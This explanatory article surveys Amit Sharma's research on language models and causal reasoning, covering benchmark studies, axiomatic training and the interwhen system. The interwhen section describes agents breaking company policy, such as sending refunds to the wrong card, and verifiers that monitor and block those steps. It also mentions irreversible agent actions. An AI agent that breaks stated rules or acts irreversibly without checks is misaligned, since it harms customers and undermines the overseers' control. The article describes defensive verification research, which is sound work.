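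## Experiments on language models and his views on their reliability

### A change of mind

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out, Sharma expected it to fail at questions about cause and effect. Language models learn from text, and he believed that causal answers require data from interventions, in which someone changes the cause and observes the result. He said in June 2023 on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* that he had been "quite smug" about this. Then he asked ChatGPT whether smoking causes lung cancer, and it answered correctly. He suspected that the question was too common, so he asked whether lung cancer causes smoking, and it correctly answered no. He went on to test, one by one, the causal relationships that researchers in his field usually discuss, and found the accuracy "just astounding".

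He then studied the models more systematically with Kıcıman, Ness and Tan. In one set of experiments, they gave a model the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which affects the other. Statistical methods often can't answer this from data alone, because different causal graphs can produce the same correlations. Analysts normally have to use their knowledge of the subject to decide the directions the data leave open, and the researchers wanted to see whether a language model could supply that knowledge. Kıcıman said on the podcast that the model did better than the best data-based methods. He added that its task was different, since it relied on its training text rather than on data about the variables, and he doubted that it could identify a causal relationship nobody had yet studied.

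The wording of the question affected the results. When the researchers added one line telling the model that it was an expert in causal reasoning, accuracy rose by 5 percentage points. It rose further when they asked the model to pick the more likely direction instead of asking about each direction separately. Sharma found the first gain "quite shocking". A method that improves this much with one added line may also get worse with another. Some errors came from the questions themselves. For example, the benchmark accepted only one answer for ozone and radiation, but the direction of the effect depends on whether the ozone is at ground level or in the stratosphere.

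### Necessary and sufficient causes

Other experiments tested whether language models could identify what caused a particular event. In one story, Alice catches a ball that would otherwise have hit a brick wall with a window behind it. The model has to say whether Alice kept the window safe.

An action is a *necessary* cause if the event would not have happened without it. Alice's catch wasn't necessary, because the wall would have stopped the ball. An action is a *sufficient* cause if it guarantees the event whatever else happens. Her catch was sufficient, because the window would have been safe even if the wall had collapsed. Sharma pointed out that people might intuitively say Alice made no difference, so a model has to distinguish the two meanings to answer both questions correctly.

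GPT-4 got about 86% right on a collection of such stories, while GPT-3.5 did poorly. Causality researchers had collected the stories over the previous decade, and many appear in textbooks, so GPT-4 might have memorised the answers. To test this, the researchers wrote new stories set in a laboratory, in which Alice might drop a test tube instead of catching a ball. GPT-4 did about as well on these, so it probably wasn't relying on memorised answers to each story. But it may still have learned the general pattern of these puzzles from the many discussions of them. These results are for models from 2023, which much stronger ones have since replaced.

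### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues argue that language models only repeat causal facts. They start from a theorem that no amount of observational data can determine causal answers without further causal assumptions. But text also contains conclusions that people have drawn from experiments. For example, Wikipedia includes the fact that temperature falls with altitude, so a model that learns which words go together can give the right answer without analysing any measurements. Zečević and colleagues call these patterns "correlations of causal facts". Their theory also explains why models are sometimes wrong, since plenty of text contains false causal claims. Their own tests suggested that the models of the time didn't even repeat causal facts well.

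The two groups hardly disagree on questions like altitude and temperature. Kıcıman described a model as having absorbed common sense and expert knowledge from the internet and recalling the right fact at the right moment. He said the experiments could show whether a model turned a given fact into a correct answer in a new context, but not how likely it was to have memorised that fact. Good recall is useful in itself to someone drafting a causal graph. On his homepage, Sharma now claims accuracy of up to 96% for LLM-based methods on questions of cause and effect in fields such as medicine and climate science. That figure probably measures how well the methods apply what scientists already know. The objection matters more for stories like Alice's and for formal problems with invented variables, where a model can't recall the answer.

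Sharma has since worked on distinguishing reasoning from memorisation in language models. His publications include *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), which *Better Think Thrice* (2026) describes as a method for altering test problems to check whether a model is reasoning or has memorised the originals.

### How newer models do

CLadder, a program released in 2023, generates formal causal questions. Each question describes a small causal graph, gives some probabilities, and asks something with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an action makes an outcome more likely. Recent models regularly score over 90%, but Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found several signs that this isn't causal reasoning:

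- A simple statistical classifier that used only superficial features of the questions reached 87%.
- When the researchers deleted the background conditions and the causal graph, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.
- When they deleted probabilities needed for the calculation, models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.
- In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong.

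Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from the many public copies of its questions. Comparing two of the given probabilities produces the right answer to many of the questions, so even a reader who had never seen them before might answer correctly without the graph. But that doesn't explain how models beat chance without the numbers they need.

The same researchers tested leading models on CounterBench, a newer set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names, and all scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is no better than guessing. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers seem to have asked for one-word answers, which would leave a model little room to work through a problem. Their simple classifier, trained only on CLadder, also scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so language models that had learned the same shortcuts should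 have beaten chance too.

Tan, Sharma's co-author on the 2023 study, helped to build a harder test, described in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The team considered the wording of both CLadder and CounterBench ambiguous. They generated questions of 18 types, calculated the answers exactly, and limited the share that a model could solve without causal reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 46.1%, scoring 31% on the probability that a cause was necessary and 40% on the probability that it was sufficient. These scores aren't comparable with GPT-4's 86% on the stories, because the new questions require calculations on graphs of up to ten variables. GPT-5.4-mini is also a small model, so its results are weak evidence of what the largest models can do. Training on about 66,600 generated examples raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters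 (adjustable numbers), from 25.1% to 53.0%.

### Axiomatic training

Sharma's group had already tried to teach causal rules with generated examples. In axiomatic training, a program generates thousands of short demonstrations of one rule, and a model trains on them until it can apply the rule to new cases. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) started with transitivity: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A typical training example reads "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes." In another, the question might be whether X3 causes X1, with the answer "No". The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025.

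They first trained a model from scratch on 175,000 examples. It had 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Because it was trained on nothing else, it couldn't have encountered the test questions before. The training examples used chains of 3 to 6 variables with random names, and the tests included chains of 7 to 15. Variety in the training data was essential. A model trained only on chains with every arrow pointing forward could handle longer chains of the same sort, but not reversed arrows or branches. Adding chains with some arrows flipped at random largely fixed this.

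On one of the harder tests, which combined flipped arrows, shuffled sentences and up to nine variables, the best small model scored 76% at the greatest length, compared with 74% for Gemini Pro, 79% for Phi-3 and 90% for GPT-4. On branching graphs with 12 variables, the best small model scored 71% and GPT-4 scored 86%. The small model had therefore learned something more general than its training examples and performed about as well as models many times its size, although GPT-4 was clearly ahead on this rule.

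The models ranked differently on *d-separation*, a rule for reading off a causal graph which variables should be statistically independent. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. Controlling for B blocks a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), just as comparing customers with the same travel plans blocks the misleading route in the tent example. A *collider* (A → B ← C) blocks the path unless the analyst controls for B or one of B's effects. On branching graphs with five variables, the small model scored 70% and GPT-4 scored 53%. With 12 variables, both scored 52%.

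The researchers also further trained a version of Llama, an existing language model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on two benchmarks by other groups. On the d-separation questions in CLEAR, its accuracy rose from 33% to 50% on multiple choice, where GPT-4 scored 36.7%. On the yes-or-no questions, its accuracy rose to 70%, compared with 63.3% for GPT-4, but the preprint gives the starting accuracy as 30% in its introduction and 60% in its results table. The table is probably right, because 30% would be far worse than guessing. All of these scores are consistent with a test of only 30 questions, where a gain of 10 points would be three more correct answers.

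Corr2Cause tests whether a model can judge if a causal claim follows from the correlations between variables in an invented system. Training on transitivity raised Llama's F1 score from 0.18 to 0.37, above GPT-4's 0.29, while training on d-separation raised it only to 0.20. The transitivity-trained model was still unreliable, since only 28% of the causal claims it accepted were correct.

Sharma makes a stronger claim for axiomatic training on his homepage, where he writes that it has given an 8-billion-parameter model "nearly double the accuracy" of frontier models in causal reasoning. The preprint's results don't support this. The trained model's F1 score on Corr2Cause was double that of the same Llama model before training, but about 28% higher than GPT-4's. Its advantage over GPT-4 on CLEAR's multiple-choice questions was about 36%. The homepage may refer to other experiments, and GPT-4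 is in any case no longer a frontier model.

Vashishtha and colleagues also suggest that the web may contain many rough demonstrations of causal rules, and that GPT-4 may have gained its own ability by learning the rules from them. This would partly answer the parrot objection, because a model that has learned transitivity from text can apply it to variables that no text has mentioned, as the 67-million-parameter model did.

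### Checking the steps with interwhen

Training can make errors rarer but can't guarantee that a particular answer follows the rules. In 2026, Sharma and his colleagues released interwhen, which checks a model's reasoning while the model is still working. It uses *verifiers*, programs that test whether an answer or an intermediate step obeys stated rules.

Suppose a shop's written policy says that refunds must go back to the original payment method. Before the system goes into use, a strong language model reads the policy and writes a verifier that compares the two payment methods. Later, an AI agent handling a customer's return tries to send the refund to a different card. interwhen reads the relevant values from the agent's work so far, runs the verifier, blocks the refund and reports the error to the agent, which then tries again. If the agent still breaks a rule after five corrections,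 the system gives no answer. The agent can take steps that it can undo without waiting, because the checks run in parallel and interrupt only when they find a violation.

Bhat and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. On 114 telecom tasks, the score of Qwen3-30B, an open model, rose from 32.2% to 87.7%, with slightly less text generated than before. The written policy accounts for only a small part of the gain:

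| Verifiers in use | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| From the written policy | 42.1% |
| Also from failures in earlier runs | 71.1% |
| Also from the user's request | 87.7% |

The largest gain came from studying earlier runs, which revealed rules that the policy had left out or stated loosely. For example, the policy allowed a data top-up of at most 2 GB, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. A company could improve its own rules in the same way, but rules learned from a benchmark's failures may help less on unfamiliar tasks. The benefit was smaller when the agent had to work with a simulated customer, with results rising from 24.6% to 55.3%. On a travel benchmark, the much stronger GPT-5.4 improved only from 55.0% to 57.7%.

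A simple model shows when checking should help. Let *δ* be the chance that an agent that has followed the rules so far breaks one at the next step, and *γ* the chance that an agent that has broken one recovers by itself. In the long run, the agent complies for a fraction *γ*/(*γ* + *δ*) of the time. For two of the telecom rules, the researchers estimated that *δ* was 0.45 and *γ* was 0, so an unchecked agent would eventually break a rule and never recover. With interwhen, every violation of these rules led to a correction at the next step, so the chance of recovery was 1 and the long-run fraction is 1/(1 + 0.45), or about 69%. In the actual runs, which are short, compliance rose from 62% to 100%. The same analysis shows that false alarms can cancel the benefit if they disrupt work that was going well.

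The system guarantees that any answer it gives will satisfy all the verifiers, but only if it reads the agent's state correctly. If interwhen misreads which card the customer used, even a perfect verifier will approve the wrong refund. Such errors were rare in tests. Bhat and colleagues found 5 wrong values among about 12,000 taken from a model's reasoning about mazes, and none in 14,587 tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to act. Free-form conversation in a hospital or a court would probably be harder to read than either.

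An incomplete set of rules is arguably the bigger problem, since a verifier can't catch a violation that no rule covers. Vague rules cause the opposite error, where verifiers block harmless actions. This sometimes happened on a safety benchmark with verifiers based on a rule against using tools before having "the necessary information".

### Agents and human experts

Sharma sees language models as assistants to experts. In the 2023 podcast he said that statisticians are good at estimating effects once they have a causal graph, but that drawing the graph takes so much expert time that many analyses never happen. A language model could draft the graph from a system's documentation for an expert to correct. It could also suggest checks similar to DoWhy's placebo test by naming real variables that can't affect the outcome. The PyWhy-LLM project now pursues this idea.

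Sharma was more cautious about the explanations that models give for their answers. One of the datasets in the 2023 study concerned nerve pain, and the researchers didn't know the medical terms in it. The model's explanations helped them follow its answers, but he warned that people without expertise "may be fooled" by reasoning that only sounds right. A doctor could use the same explanations to notice mistakes and decide when to trust the model.

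Agents make this harder, because they can act before an expert has looked. Sharma discussed agents and DoWhy in an interview recorded in Bengaluru in March 2025 for the Causal Bandits Podcast episode *MSFT Scientist*. In the episode notes, the host, Alex Molak, asks whether the technology is ready for production. In *Introducing Interwhen*, a talk by Lara and Sharma that Microsoft Research published on May 14, 2026, Sharma points out that agents can send emails, change a company's database or move a robot, and that some of these actions can't be undone. He therefore considers it critical to check the intermediate actions as well as the final result. He considers a second language model an unreliable judge because it can miss subtle errors. Formal verifiers are reliable, he says, but have mostly been limited to mathematics and code. His stated goal is a future "where all agentic execution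 is verified".

Microsoft Research's *Agentic Verifiers* (2025) describes a project that Sharma works on, which aims to extend such checks to medical and legal reasoning. The approach will be harder to apply in these fields than to refunds, because experts often disagree about what the rules require.

On his Microsoft profile, Sharma asks how to plan for algorithms going wrong as they spread into healthcare, education, finance and criminal justice. He writes that better algorithms alone do little to solve what is "really a sociological problem", because the outcome also depends on the people who use the algorithm and the society around them. interwhen addresses only part of that problem, since it can make an agent follow a company's policy, but people still have to decide whether the policy is good.
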